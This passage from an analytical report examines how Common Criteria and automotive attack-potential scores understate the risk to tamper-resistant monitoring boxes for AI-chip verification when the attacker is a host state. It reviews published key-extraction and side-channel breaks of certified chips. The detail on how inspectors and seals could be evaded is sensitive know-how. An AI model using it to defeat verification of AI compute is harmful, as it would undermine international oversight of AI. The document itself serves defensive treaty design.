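ETSI warns that Common Criteria points can understate slow threats, such as the development of quantum computers. Suppose inspectors must be able to rely on the monitoring box's signatures for ten years, and would need two more years to replace the boxes and one to trust the new design. Any attack that takes less than 13 years is then a critical risk. The points for time stop rising after six months, so they cannot show whether an attack would take more or less than 13 years.

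The third mapping is an example in an annex of ISO/SAE 21434, and carmakers may use other methods. The ratings have practical consequences because a UN regulation requires a risk assessment before a vehicle can be approved for sale. The standard also gives two simpler methods as examples. Breier and Hou show that both rate every attack requiring physical access as "very low" in feasibility, whatever the quality of the device. A key shared by a whole fleet and reachable through an open testing port gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested security chip. These methods would give false assurance about a monitoring box in the attacker's own building, because the attacker already has physical access to it.

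None of the three mappings comes with a calibration against attack data. Ruddle et al. and ETSI explain how to calculate their figures but do not report how often attacks at each level happened or succeeded, and Breier and Hou describe the ISO/SAE figures as example values. The mappings may still help a company decide which weakness to fix first, but they give a treaty designer no reason to think that "very low" or a 1 means any particular percentage.

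Computer scientists can calculate an upper bound on risk when they specify the attacker in full. Lanzinger, Reiche and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification*, do this for a system that runs the same program on two untrusted machines and releases a result only if both agree. They define what the attacker can read and change, use verification software to derive every attack that could succeed under that definition, and then compute the bound. It holds only for the attacker they describe. They rely on organisational measures to prevent physical access to the system, but a host state has physical access to verification hardware from the first day.

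### One attack, four ratings

Breier and Hou also tested how much the points method's ratings vary when the hardware stays the same. They scored four known kinds of attack on car electronics, each against a chip without specific defences, for different attackers. The *first attacker* has to work out the method, while a *follower* repeats a published one. The follower may be the car's owner, a workshop that has the car for a few days, or an outsider who would have to remove the part and put it back unnoticed. The ratings in the table are for feasibility, so "high" means an easy attack, the reverse of its meaning in Common Criteria.

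| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower: owner | Follower: workshop | Follower: outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open testing port | 4 (high) | 3 (high) | 7 (high) | 13 (high) |
| Getting past an access check with a voltage glitch | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 12 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Working out a key from power draw | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 12 (high) | 18 (medium) |
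| Disrupting a start-up or update check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) | 15 (medium) | 21 (low) |

The electromagnetic attack can get any rating on the scale against the same chip, depending on whether the method has been published and how much access the attacker has. The first attacker needs up to six months (17), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 27. Once someone has published the method, another expert can repeat the attack within a week (1), and the total drops to 11. A workshop's limited access raises that total to 15, and an outsider's raises it to 21. If the attack would have a major impact, its risk value across these cases ranges from 1 to 4 on the standard's five-step scale.

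Part of the swing comes from the scale's uneven steps. In ISO/SAE 21434, the points for time jump from 4 for up to one month to 17 for up to six months, while the medium and low bands are only 6 and 5 points wide. The finer steps in CCMB's general table would make the jump smaller for many attacks, but an attack that takes between five and six months would still get 27 points before publication and 11 after it, and the chip would drop from AVA_VAN.5 to AVA_VAN.2.

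The score rightly changes when an attack is published, because publication makes the attack easier. But this means the score describes the state of public knowledge and the attacker as well as the device, and a treaty that recorded only "27 points" would leave out both.

To limit this instability, Breier and Hou propose four rules. Analysts should normally assume a follower, since cars stay in service for over a decade and attack methods spread. They should assume the widest access that any relevant attacker has. They should give no credit for resistance that lacks the required evidence, because a rating of "very low" is already a claim of strong resistance, whether or not anyone has checked. When the evidence exists, they should use the values it supports.

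A description of the defences does not count as evidence of resistance. Breier and Hou mention a cipher whose simple error check failed against lasers, because a laser usually flips several neighbouring bits at once. They also cite a defence that shuffled the order of operations to hide a key but leaked information while generating the shuffle.

The evidence they require depends on the stakes. If an attack would have a severe impact on only one unit, a summary of the evaluation is enough. They want test results that analysts can review for themselves if the attack would also expose other units or defeat a check that other protections depend on, or if someone has published an attack on the same family of components. A monitoring box with its own signing key might need only a summary, whereas boxes that shared one key would need the full results.

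The rule makes a large difference in the worked example, an imaginary control unit for a car. An attack on the unit's security module through its power draw scores 27 points and counts as a low risk if the supplier provides an evaluation summary. Without the summary, the attack scores 8 points and the risk rises to the maximum.

Suppose nobody has tested whether the monitoring box's security chip leaks its key through its power draw. The default score is again 8, for a proficient follower (3) with specialised tools (4), public information (0), unlimited access (0) and up to a week (1). Under the general table, a product with an 8-point attack fails at every AVA_VAN level. The mesh around the chip would also need testing before it could add any points to the score, and Breier and Hou give no default values for attacks that break into an enclosure.

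For a new device this is a sounder starting point than the designer's own estimate, because it makes the burden of proof explicit, but it does not produce a probability. The default values are a convention that Breier and Hou derived from published attacks, and they expect other analysts to choose different ones. They checked the method against ten published attacks on car components and found that it would have required testing in every case, assuming a major impact or worse. As they point out, all ten attacks succeeded, so the check cannot show how often the method would require tests of hardware that was already strong enough.

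### How far evaluators agree

A score would also be of little use if competent evaluators gave the same attack very different points. The evidence on this is mostly indirect. Greiner and colleagues, cited by Breier and Hou, criticised the points method from within the car industry for giving inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality. They identified window of opportunity as the factor that analysts interpret most differently. Breier and Hou also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found that this factor does not separate remote attacks from physical ones and replaced expert judgement with a simulation.

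These criticisms identify a weak factor, but they do not show how often analysts disagree. Breier and Hou have not tested whether analysts applying Breier and Hou's rules agree, and they leave a study with independent teams to future work. Evaluators in a Common Criteria laboratory may well agree more closely than car engineers do, since they score attacks for a living and a certification body reviews their work. A treaty body could test this cheaply by giving several laboratories the same written attack and comparing their scores.

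A small disagreement between evaluators could change the monitoring box's grade. On the general table, counting the mesh layout as restricted lowered the seven-week attack from 28 points to 24, and the box failed AVA_VAN.5. Rating equipment one level lower would have the same result. Rating elapsed time, expertise or window of opportunity one level lower would leave 25 points, the minimum to pass. Lowering any two of the five factors by one level would fail the box. If one evaluator rated every factor a level lower and another rated every factor a level higher, their totals would be 11 and 46.

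## How the score changes when the attacker is a state

Evaluators would have to rescore the monitoring box for a different attacker, even if they agreed on every factor. The scores of 28 in the general table and 34 in the sealed-box table are for an outsider who has to steal a drawing and get three undisturbed weeks with someone else's equipment. The host state owns the building and may already have the drawing.

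### What a state can spend

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and sorts attackers by their resources into five "operational capacity" categories. These run from OC1, a hobbyist with a few days and $1,000, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The table compares the three strongest categories with the highest entries in the Common Criteria scoring tables.

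| | People | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |
| Highest entries in the scoring tables | Experts in at least two fields | More than six months (general), or in one phase more than four months (smartcards) or one month (sealed boxes) | Several types of instrument above €200,000 each |

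The top of the scoring tables corresponds roughly to the low end of an ordinary state operation. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. An OC3 group could carry out the seven-week attack on the monitoring box, which requires one expert and one bench of tools.

The OC4 budget is only $10 million for 100 people, or $100,000 each, which leaves little for instruments. This makes sense because such an institution already has "vast infrastructure". RAND warns against judging security by the full cost of developing an attack, because states reuse their capabilities many times and each further attack costs them much less. A Common Criteria score counts the full effort, as if every attacker started with nothing.

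These figures are rough. RAND drew up the categories for the theft of AI models, mostly by hackers and spies, and its experts agreed less about the capabilities of the two strongest categories than about those of the weaker ones. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. RAND expects organisations to have a much harder time when a state uses its powers on its own soil, as a host state would, so the categories probably understate a host state's advantages.

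Petrie and Aarne expect similar numbers for chips under a treaty. A state that cheats covertly might use hundreds of specialists, and one that openly breaks the treaty might use thousands. The covert figure is lower partly because every additional person could leak the secret.

### What still costs the host state something

The *window of opportunity* hardly limits the host state. Its staff have nearly six months between inspections, and the attack needs three weeks. They do have to keep the box signing while they work, because the inspecting side would notice a gap in the stream of hashes.

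The seals make little difference to this factor because CCMB and ENISA both define unlimited access by the risk of detection *during* access. Read literally, that definition excludes later detection, such as inspectors finding a torn seal three months afterwards.

*Knowledge* adds no points if both sides work from a published design, as Baker and colleagues propose. If the developer instead gives the host state the drawings under a non-disclosure agreement, they count as restricted and still add points, because ENISA's smartcard rules classify information by how well the developer protects it, not by whether a particular attacker has it. The points would then reflect how hard the drawings are for an outsider to get, even though the host state's engineers are already using them.

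This factor can even raise the score for knowledge the attacker already has. Petrie and Aarne point out that states may help to design the hardware and could make an enclosure vulnerable to one particular laser attack. Only a few engineers would know about the flaw, so an attack that depended on it would need "critical" knowledge, worth 11 points in the general table, even though those engineers work for the attacker.

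The host state also has no trouble getting *samples*. It can use the drawings to build its own practice boxes, and the box it wants to attack is already in its data centre.

Elapsed time still adds points when the attacker is a state, but a state can shorten it by adding staff. The general table counts elapsed time and ignores the size of the team. Suppose an attack with a public design, unlimited access and ordinary tools takes one expert seven months. It scores 25 points, 19 for time and 6 for expertise. If ten experts in the same field could divide the work evenly and finish in three weeks, the attack would score 4 + 6 = 10 for the same number of working hours. Few attacks can be divided this evenly, because some steps have to wait for others. For example, nobody can measure the chip until someone has got through the mesh. For sealed boxes, ENISA largely avoids the problem of team size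 by telling evaluators to count labour time.

*Expertise* and *equipment* depend on which state is attacking. A large state employs the specialists and owns the instruments, though it has other uses for both, while a small one might have neither. ENISA's lists differ on which instruments are rare. The list for sealed boxes rates a focused ion beam as specialised and a 3D X-ray scanner as bespoke, while the smartcard list rates 3D X-ray workstations as specialised and high-end ion beams as bespoke. This difference can change a score by several points, but it would hardly matter to a government laboratory that had both instruments.

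Any host state under an open-design treaty therefore gets custody of the hardware, the drawings and the spare boxes without effort, even if its laboratories are modest. Only some states already have the necessary skill and equipment, so the main rescoring keeps the points for those two factors.

### The monitoring box rescored

The attack itself does not change. The sealed-box figures below combine the two phases.

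| Factor | General table: outsider | General table: host state | Sealed boxes: outsider | Sealed boxes: host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Samples | Included in window | Included in window | 7 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **28** | **17** | **34** | **19** |
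| **Highest level met** | **AVA_VAN.5** | **AVA_VAN.3** | **AVA_VAN.4** | **AVA_VAN.3** |

In the general table, publishing the drawings lowers the score from 28 to 21, and unlimited access then lowers it to 17. In the sealed-box table, the same two steps lower it from 34 to 31 and then to 26, and free samples lower it to 19.

That last step goes beyond ENISA's rules. ENISA assumes that an attacker has to obtain each sample, so its table has no entry of 0 for samples, and even a box without its final firmware adds 1 point. A laboratory that followed the table would stop at 26 and rate the box AVA_VAN.4, but 19 is more realistic for a state that has the boxes in its own racks.

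If the drawings count as restricted, the total becomes 20 in the general table, just enough for AVA_VAN.4, and 21 in the other table, which leaves the box at AVA_VAN.3. A non-disclosure agreement with the attacker could therefore raise the box's grade by one level in the general table without making the attack any harder.

A stricter evaluator might also remove the points for expertise and equipment, reasoning that this particular state already has both. That leaves 7 points in either table, all for time, and the box fails at every level.

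The design would have to be much stronger to regain AVA_VAN.5 against the host state. In the general table, the developer would have to make the same attack take more than four months instead of seven weeks, which would bring the total to 15 + 6 + 4 = 25. In the sealed-box table, AVA_VAN.5 requires 35 points, and time, expertise and equipment can add up to at most 38, so even the easiest attack would need close to the highest score on all three.

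One can fairly argue that the Common Criteria method worked as intended, since the 28 points were right for an outsider and a laboratory would have arrived at 17 from the start if the security target had described the host state's data centre. A treaty body should insist on such a security target, because "AVA_VAN.5" in a list of certified products does not show which attacker the laboratory had in mind.

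### How long each side can search

Both rescored totals depend on the seven-week attack being the easiest one, but the laboratory knows only that its evaluators found none easier. An OC4 operation has 1,200 person-months, 400 times the three person-months that ENISA expects a laboratory to spend testing a new chip. Many of its people would be doing other work, such as recruiting informants, but even ten specialists attacking the box for a year would have 120 person-months, 40 times the laboratory's allowance.

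A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the box has a weakness that takes 60 person-months to find on average, and that each month of searching is as likely to reveal it as any other. The chance of finding it in *T* person-months is

1 − e^(−*T*/60).

The laboratory, with three person-months, has a 5 per cent chance of finding the weakness, while the ten specialists have an 86 per cent chance. The 60-month figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one for any device. But the model shows that an honest and competent laboratory could easily miss a weakness that a state would probably find. If exploiting that weakness were rated at fewer than 17 points, the score on file would be too high.

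The state may also know techniques that the laboratory does not. By definition, OC5 staff have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A score that still includes the work of inventing a technique can also overstate the effort a state needs, because an intelligence agency might have invented the same technique ten years earlier and kept it secret.

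The factor of 40 may be too high. A simple device may have few weaknesses to find, however long the search. Ten people who study one device will repeat some of each other's work. Evaluators also start with the developer's documents, and sometimes with open samples, so they may achieve as much in three months as an outsider would in a year. That advantage would be smaller under a treaty, because the host state would have the drawings too. Outsiders have also broken certified hardware years after it went on sale, so the evaluators' head start is not always enough.

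### Separate keys for every box

If every box has its own signing key, a host state that has broken one box needs another three weeks of the expert's time to break the next. For 500 boxes, that is 60,000 hours, or about 28 years for one person at ENISA's 180 hours a month. Exploitation accounts for 11 of the 19 points left in the sealed-box table. If the boxes shared a key, those 11 points would disappear, and the remaining 8 would be too few for any rating.

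Each repetition also risks triggering the sensors and erasing a key. If the expert triggers them in one attempt out of fifty, the state has a 90 per cent chance of opening five boxes without erasing a key, but only a 36 per cent chance of opening fifty. This is the strongest argument for separate keys, because a state cannot remove the risk just by spending more. It could practise until the failure rate fell, but the rate would have to be extremely low for it to open hundreds of boxes without a single failure.

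The argument depends on the state having to break many boxes to commit the violation. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing sensitive data might take one compromised device, while evading limits on the use of AI chips might take thousands or millions. For the monitoring box, the number depends largely on the layout of the state's data centres. A state that could fit all of its forbidden training into one building would need to break only the boxes on that building's cables.

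The attack also has to stay slow. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state with a working method could turn it into a systematic process, and 28 expert-years is well within the 100 person-years of an OC4 operation. If engineers could exploit a flaw over the network, the attack might take minutes per box, even with different keys in each one.

Finally, nobody may keep a list of the keys. A developer who generated all 500 and stored copies would give the host state's spies a single target more valuable than any one box. Each box should generate its own key and never release it. ENISA's smartcard rules put such keys in their most protected class, since even the developer cannot learn them. The inspecting side must also record which public key belongs to which box before the boxes leave its control, or the host state could register its own key.

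### Random choice and surprise inspections

The host state has an unlimited window because it knows when the inspectors will come. With two scheduled visits a year, its expert can start the day after one visit and finish months before the next. If the visits came without warning at random times, the chance that at least one fell within a three-week attack would be

1 − e^(−21*r*/365),

where *r* is the average number of visits a year.

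| Unannounced visits per year | Chance of a visit during the attack |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 52 | 95% |

Surprise visits would therefore justify restoring some of the points for window of opportunity. With the outsider's values, the box scores 21 in the general table and returns to AVA_VAN.4. In the sealed-box table it scores 24, one point short of AVA_VAN.4.

An evaluator might go further and rate the window of opportunity as "none", as in CCMB's example of regular patrols that would discover an intruder. This would remove the attack from the assessment. CCMB does not allow this rating where the product's physical environment is unknown, and inspectors who visit once a month know little about a building that the host state runs.

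Surprise inspections work only if inspectors reach the box before the expert can close it and clear the bench away. A treaty that let the host state hold inspectors at the gate for a day could lose most of the benefit. The Biological Weapons Convention, which Petrie and Aarne cite as a precedent for impromptu inspections, is a poor example because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

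Inspectors must also examine a box that the state has opened. If they check 25 of the 500 boxes at random on each visit, they have a 5 per cent chance per visit of detecting a single opened box. If the state has opened ten, they have a 40 per cent chance of detecting at least one. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise tampering in the boxes they check. Once the expert has copied the key and closed the case, a surprise visit is no better than a scheduled one unless the attack left traces.

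The host state could also keep a box out of the sample by reporting it lost or broken. Petrie and Aarne raise this possibility for companies that might tamper with a few of their own chips. The treaty would need a strict limit on missing boxes, and inspectors would have to collect every broken one.

Random choice also helps before installation. If inspectors draw lots to decide which box goes to which site, a state that has doctored a few boxes in the factory cannot choose where they go. But drawing lots does not protect against a flaw in the shared design, because every box has it.

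### A stricter scoring table

A treaty body could also write its own rules. CCMB lets an evaluation authority require a different way of calculating attack potential. It also lets whoever writes the security requirements specify what the attackers have, such as expert skill and specialised equipment, instead of giving only an attack potential level. The requirements for a monitoring box could state that the attacker has the drawings, as many boxes as needed, and unlimited access.

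Laboratories would then score knowledge and window of opportunity at 0 for every attack. If the threshold for AVA_VAN.5 stayed at 25, no attack that took two months or less could reach it, even one that required experts in several fields and several types of bespoke equipment (7 + 8 + 9 = 24). A box would therefore earn that grade only if the laboratory had found no successful attack that took two months or less. This is much easier to interpret than the present AVA_VAN.5, but two months is a very short time for a state.

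The body could therefore extend the table upwards, with entries for one, three and ten years, for teams of ten or a hundred, and for budgets from RAND's categories. A box might then reach a new "state" level only if its easiest attack needed, say, fifty experts for two years.

A higher threshold requires stronger evidence. Evaluators can extrapolate from power readings, but they have no measurements for estimating how long fifty experts would take to find a way through a new mesh. They could search for longer, but matching the work of even ten specialists over a year would take 40 times the testing that ENISA expects for a new chip.

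RAND's security levels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, are worded cautiously. Level 4 is for a system that "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations. Level 5 requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the same for OC5 operations.

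## What happened to certified hardware that was later attacked

RAND would not need its cautious wording if products with high grades had a long record of surviving attack. Laboratories have evaluated products under Common Criteria for more than 25 years, and independent researchers have since attacked some of them. Their results give some idea of whether products with higher grades were broken less often or took more effort to break.

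### Certificates matched to known flaws

The widest check so far is *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which compared 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of security flaws. The database does not list certificates, so the study's software matched products by name. It accepted a match only if the maker and version number agreed and the product names were very similar. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 per cent of the matches were correct.

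The software found 3,114 known flaws in 362 certified products, about 7 per cent of the total. This is probably an undercount, since many flaws never enter the catalogue. About 59 per cent of the flaws became public after the certification date. The makers may have fixed some of the others in the certified version, but this is rarely clear from the certification documents.

Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether products at higher levels had fewer or milder flaws. They used a rank correlation, which suits an ordinal scale because it uses only the order of the levels. A value of −1 would mean that flaws always became fewer or milder as the level rose, and 0 would mean no relation.

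| Type of level | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN | −0.08 | −0.34 |

The AVA_VAN level hardly predicted the number of flaws, but higher levels did go with milder ones. Janovsky and colleagues call this relationship strong, but a correlation of −0.34 is modest by the usual standards. It means that the level accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the severity ranking. The evaluations may not have caused even that much, because the study covers many kinds of product, and small, simple products are easier to certify at a high level and may have milder flaws anyway.

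These correlations also leave out smartcards, the products for which AVA_VAN.5 matters most, and this is a bigger problem for verification hardware. The researchers found only two distinct flaws in certified smartcards, affecting 23 certificates, and concluded that the smartcard industry does not use the catalogue as its main place to report flaws. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about the kind of chip that would hold the monitoring box's signing key.

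Severity scores can also understate the risk from a host state, because the usual scoring system gives a lower score when the attacker needs physical access to the device, which a host state would have. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports a score of 4.9 out of 10, a "medium" risk, for a flaw that let an attacker copy signing keys out of AVA_VAN.5 chips.

### How far a vulnerability analysis reaches

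In *SoK*, Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, attributes flaws in certified products to nine classes of evaluation failure, from badly drawn product boundaries to outdated certificates. One class concerns the vulnerability analysis, which may fall short of the weeks of skilled attack a buyer imagines. In evaluations against the standard American sets of requirements, evaluators search public sources for known flaws, test them on the product, and assume an attacker with only Basic attack potential.

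Such a search can miss even old flaws. If a developer has not disclosed that a device contains an outdated software library, evaluators do not know to look up that library's history. New flaws are even harder to find, because nobody can write down steps for finding an unknown weakness as they can for testing a function. Patel concludes that the depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, at a laboratory that the vendor chose and pays.

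Patel's experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and is least relevant to vulnerability analysis. The review also gives no figures for how often each failure occurs. But *Breaking the Estonian ID* (Svenda, 2025) describes similar pressures from the attackers' side. In this account, vendors understand their design but know little about advanced attacks. Laboratories know the attacks, but they lack the time to study the design fully and want to keep the vendor as a customer, and users do not know what was tested.

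Patel's criticism applies less to AVA_VAN.5, where evaluators examine all the design evidence and assume a much stronger attacker. Published attacks on highly graded chips are better evidence about that level.

### A pattern in the keys

Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied a software library that generated RSA keys inside smartcards and other security chips. An RSA public key is the product of two large prime numbers, and it is safe only if nobody can work out those primes. Infineon's library chose its primes from a restricted, patterned set. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found the pattern by studying the statistics of keys from many cards, without opening a chip or taking the library apart.

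Chips with the flaw had held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 certificates since at least 2012, five years before researchers discovered it. An attacker needed only the public key, which owners normally share openly. According to Nemec and colleagues, the rented computing needed to find the private key cost at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, and half as much on average. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) gave the longest time for a 2,048-bit key as 17 days on 1,000 rented machines. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

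Infineon replied that BSI had certified the function and that nobody had known of a mathematical weakness in it. Ansper (2017) gave a similar defence in a talk about the flaw, saying that certification confirms that functions follow their specification, not that a product is safe from unknown threats. That describes much of the process fairly, but buyers of a chip certified against High attack potential might reasonably expect more. Vulnerability analysis excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and a proprietary method for choosing primes falls between an algorithm and its implementation.

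In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) ask whether BSI ever requested a justification for the recipe, which seems never to have been publicly reviewed. They quote Nemec and colleagues' complaint that certification rewards secrecy by giving extra points when attackers can't easily obtain the design. A secret design may keep out weaker attackers, but it can also delay the discovery of a flaw until millions of chips contain it.

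Bernstein and Lange also show that a capable attacker needed little information. Working part-time from the limited details in the first announcement, they had the main ideas within a day and attack software faster than the original within a week. An earlier paper had pointed out in August 2016 that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random. Bernstein and Lange's best guess is that serious attackers found the flaw years before 2017 and used it quietly. They offer no direct evidence, though successful use would have left very little.

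### Signatures that leaked through timing

Several other breaks involve ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. The chip chooses a new secret random number for every signature. Anyone who learns one of these numbers can calculate the signing key, and even a little information about the numbers used in many signatures can be enough.

*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether signing times revealed the keys held in trusted platform modules (TPMs), which protect keys inside ordinary computers. A TPM from STMicroelectronics took slightly longer to sign with some random numbers than with others. Software running on the same computer extracted its key after timing fewer than 40,000 signatures. The attack on Intel's firmware TPM needed only about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes. The researchers also extracted a key from an Intel TPM over a local network.

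The STMicroelectronics chip was certified at Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 Level 2. Its Common Criteria certificate dated from 2018, about a year before the break. The attack was almost certainly in scope, because the standard requirements for TPMs explicitly include protection against timing attacks. Moghimi and colleagues told the company in May 2019, and by September they had confirmed that a corrected chip resisted the attack.

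The EUCLEAK flaw is more troubling because evaluators missed it many times, even at the highest level. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found that one step in Infineon's ECDSA software took a varying amount of time, and that the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the variation. The flawed library had been through about 80 evaluations in 14 years, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for other chips. Roche demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5Ci, a small device people use to log in to online accounts.

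The work took two years, with long pauses. Copying a key then required a few minutes with the opened device and about a day of computing. Roche thinks better software could cut the computing time to less than an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus an oscilloscope worth about €30,000 that Roche considers unnecessary.

These figures are detailed enough to score the attack using ENISA's smartcard table. The estimate below uses high values wherever the published account supports more than one.

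| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than four months | 6 | Less than one week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access to the TOE | Fewer than ten samples | 0 | Fewer than ten samples | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Open samples or known secrets | On open sale | 0 | – | – |
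| **Total** | | **14** | | **12** |

The sum is 26 points, five short of what AVA_VAN.5 requires. A chip that is vulnerable to this attack should have received AVA_VAN.4 at best. With the cheaper oscilloscope, the equipment counts as standard, the total drops to 22, and the chip meets only AVA_VAN.3. A laboratory might choose slightly different values, but it would have to add at least five points to justify the grade the chips held.

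Roche's practice device was an ordinary smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, on which anyone could load their own software and choose the keys. In 2021 Roche and Victor Lomné had used the same approach against Google's Titan login key, which had a chip made by NXP. That attack took about ten hours with the Titan and six hours of computing. Janovsky and colleagues note that the two researchers used public certification reports to find smartcards with similar chips. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators are now supposed to consider such products.

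A certified part can also fail because another developer uses it wrongly. Janovsky and colleagues describe the Athena IDProtect, a certified smartcard whose cryptographic library was certified separately. The library offered both protected functions and faster unprotected ones, and its security target explained the difference. The card's developers probably called the fast functions by mistake, and a 2019 timing attack called Minerva recovered the card's keys. The developer of a monitoring box could make the same mistake with an excellent security chip.

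### Attacks outside the protected part

*Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2008 paper by the Cambridge researchers Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, describes attacks on two widely used payment terminals. Visa had approved both models, and the tamper protection around their most sensitive parts mostly worked as intended. But card data travelled along a line outside that protection, so an attacker with basic technical skills could record card details and PINs. Patel recalls that defeating one terminal took a small hole in the case and a paperclip. Evaluators had missed the attack because nobody had thought of one that used such cheap tools.

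The fibres that feed the recorder are a similar weak point in the monitoring box, which ENISA would class with such terminals. A laboratory could give the mesh a very high score and still miss an attack that bypasses it.

Sometimes the security target puts an easy attack out of scope. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera whose certification report states that attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network, so the evaluators probably did not test the camera's network interface. Several proposals for AI verification include camera feeds, and a host state would control the network that carried them.

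By contrast, the makers of processors for *confidential computing* said openly that their protections did not cover physical attacks. These processors encrypt a program's memory and sign statements about the software they are running, so that customers need not trust the cloud company that owns the machine. Proposals for attesting AI chips rely on similar functions. In 2025 De Meulemeester and colleagues, in *Battering RAM*, defeated the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors with a device that cost about $50. The same year Chuang and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, recorded traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted keys for signing statements about software from fully updated Intel machines, and showed that forged statements could also undermine the confidential-computing mode of Nvidia's AI chips.

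Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist attacks of this kind. That position is consistent if the main threat is a remote hacker or a dishonest administrator without tools, but it means that the signed statements alone cannot serve as evidence when the host state can open the server. Unlike the EUCLEAK chips, these processors had no physical resistance grade to fall short of, though a treaty designer might mistakenly assume that they did.

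### What the public record leaves out

In these cases, neither the cost nor the difficulty of an attack matched the chip's grade. An attacker could copy a key from an AVA_VAN.5 chip with €10,000 of equipment, or obtain a private key from a certified chip for $40,000 without physical access to it. But a few well-known breaks can't show that the grades are worthless, because the record of attacks is incomplete in several ways.

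States have good reasons to hide their successful attacks, and RAND's interviewees knew of many that had never become public. A chip with no published break may therefore be secure, or someone may have broken it without its owner knowing. The unpublished attacks make graded hardware look stronger than it is.

Unpublished failures have the opposite effect, and researchers seldom publish a year of unsuccessful work. Roche is unusual in reporting that attempts on the central calculation of Infineon's signatures failed, which is evidence that the protections there worked. Roche closed the project in the summer of 2023 and reopened it in early 2024. If it had stayed closed, outsiders might never have heard about it.

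Popularity also distorts the record of published attacks. The YubiKey, the Titan key and the Estonian identity card were attractive targets because many people relied on them, and researchers could easily buy the two login keys. A monitoring box might exist in only 500 copies, all under treaty control. Outsiders would then have no box to study, so years without a published attack would be little evidence that it was secure.

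The number of public breaks gives a minimum for the share of certified designs that can be broken, but no maximum. Suppose 100 chip designs hold AVA_VAN.5 and researchers have publicly broken five. If teams as capable as a state's had attacked all 100 and published every success, a buyer could conclude that about 5 per cent are breakable. If researchers had tried only five and broken them all, the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent.

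Counting certificates instead of designs can mislead too. If each of the 80 evaluations of Infineon's library had had an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing the EUCLEAK flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was

0.95^80 ≈ 0.017,

or less than 2 per cent. Either the chance per evaluation was much lower than 5 per cent or the evaluations were far from independent. Both are plausible. Evaluators of an updated chip reuse earlier results where they can, and they may share the earlier evaluators' assumptions about what is safe. Eighty certificates for closely related products provide much less assurance than 80 fresh searches.

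### The certifiers' defence

When a laboratory finds a weakness, the developer normally corrects it before the certification body issues a certificate, so the public never sees these successes. The better the laboratories are at finding weaknesses, the fewer easy flaws remain for outsiders to find. A fair test of certification would compare certified chips with similar uncertified ones that had received equal attention from attackers, and none of the studies above makes this comparison.

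The details of the EUCLEAK case partly support the certifiers. A specialist spent two years finding the flaw, tried several approaches that failed, and used a practice card with known keys. Roche still recommends a vulnerable security chip over a product without one. Despite the criticism, Svenda accepts that certification bodies aim to keep standards reasonably high. These are good reasons to require certification as a minimum.

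The argument that failures lay outside the certified scope is weaker. It applies to the unprotected functions in the Athena card's library and to the camera's network connection, but not to TPM-FAIL, where the requirements named timing attacks, or to EUCLEAK, where resistance to side channels was central to the evaluation. In any case, a host state would choose its attack without regard to the scope.

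Certification also covers a design, so it can miss defects in the individual units that attackers target. Bernstein and others factored 184 keys from government-issued smartcards that, according to their manufacturer and the certification authority, had passed stringent certifications. Nemec and colleagues attribute the faulty random numbers behind these keys to a manufacturing defect in some of the cards. Inspectors could check for such defects by testing the keys and random numbers of each monitoring box before installing a batch.

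### How AI changes the score of an old attack

Even an accurate grade becomes outdated as attacks improve. Eurosmart (2022), a position paper from the digital security industry, calls this "security erosion". Published methods, cheaper instruments and better software reduce the time and expertise needed to attack the same hardware. As of 2026, AI has accelerated at least part of this process.

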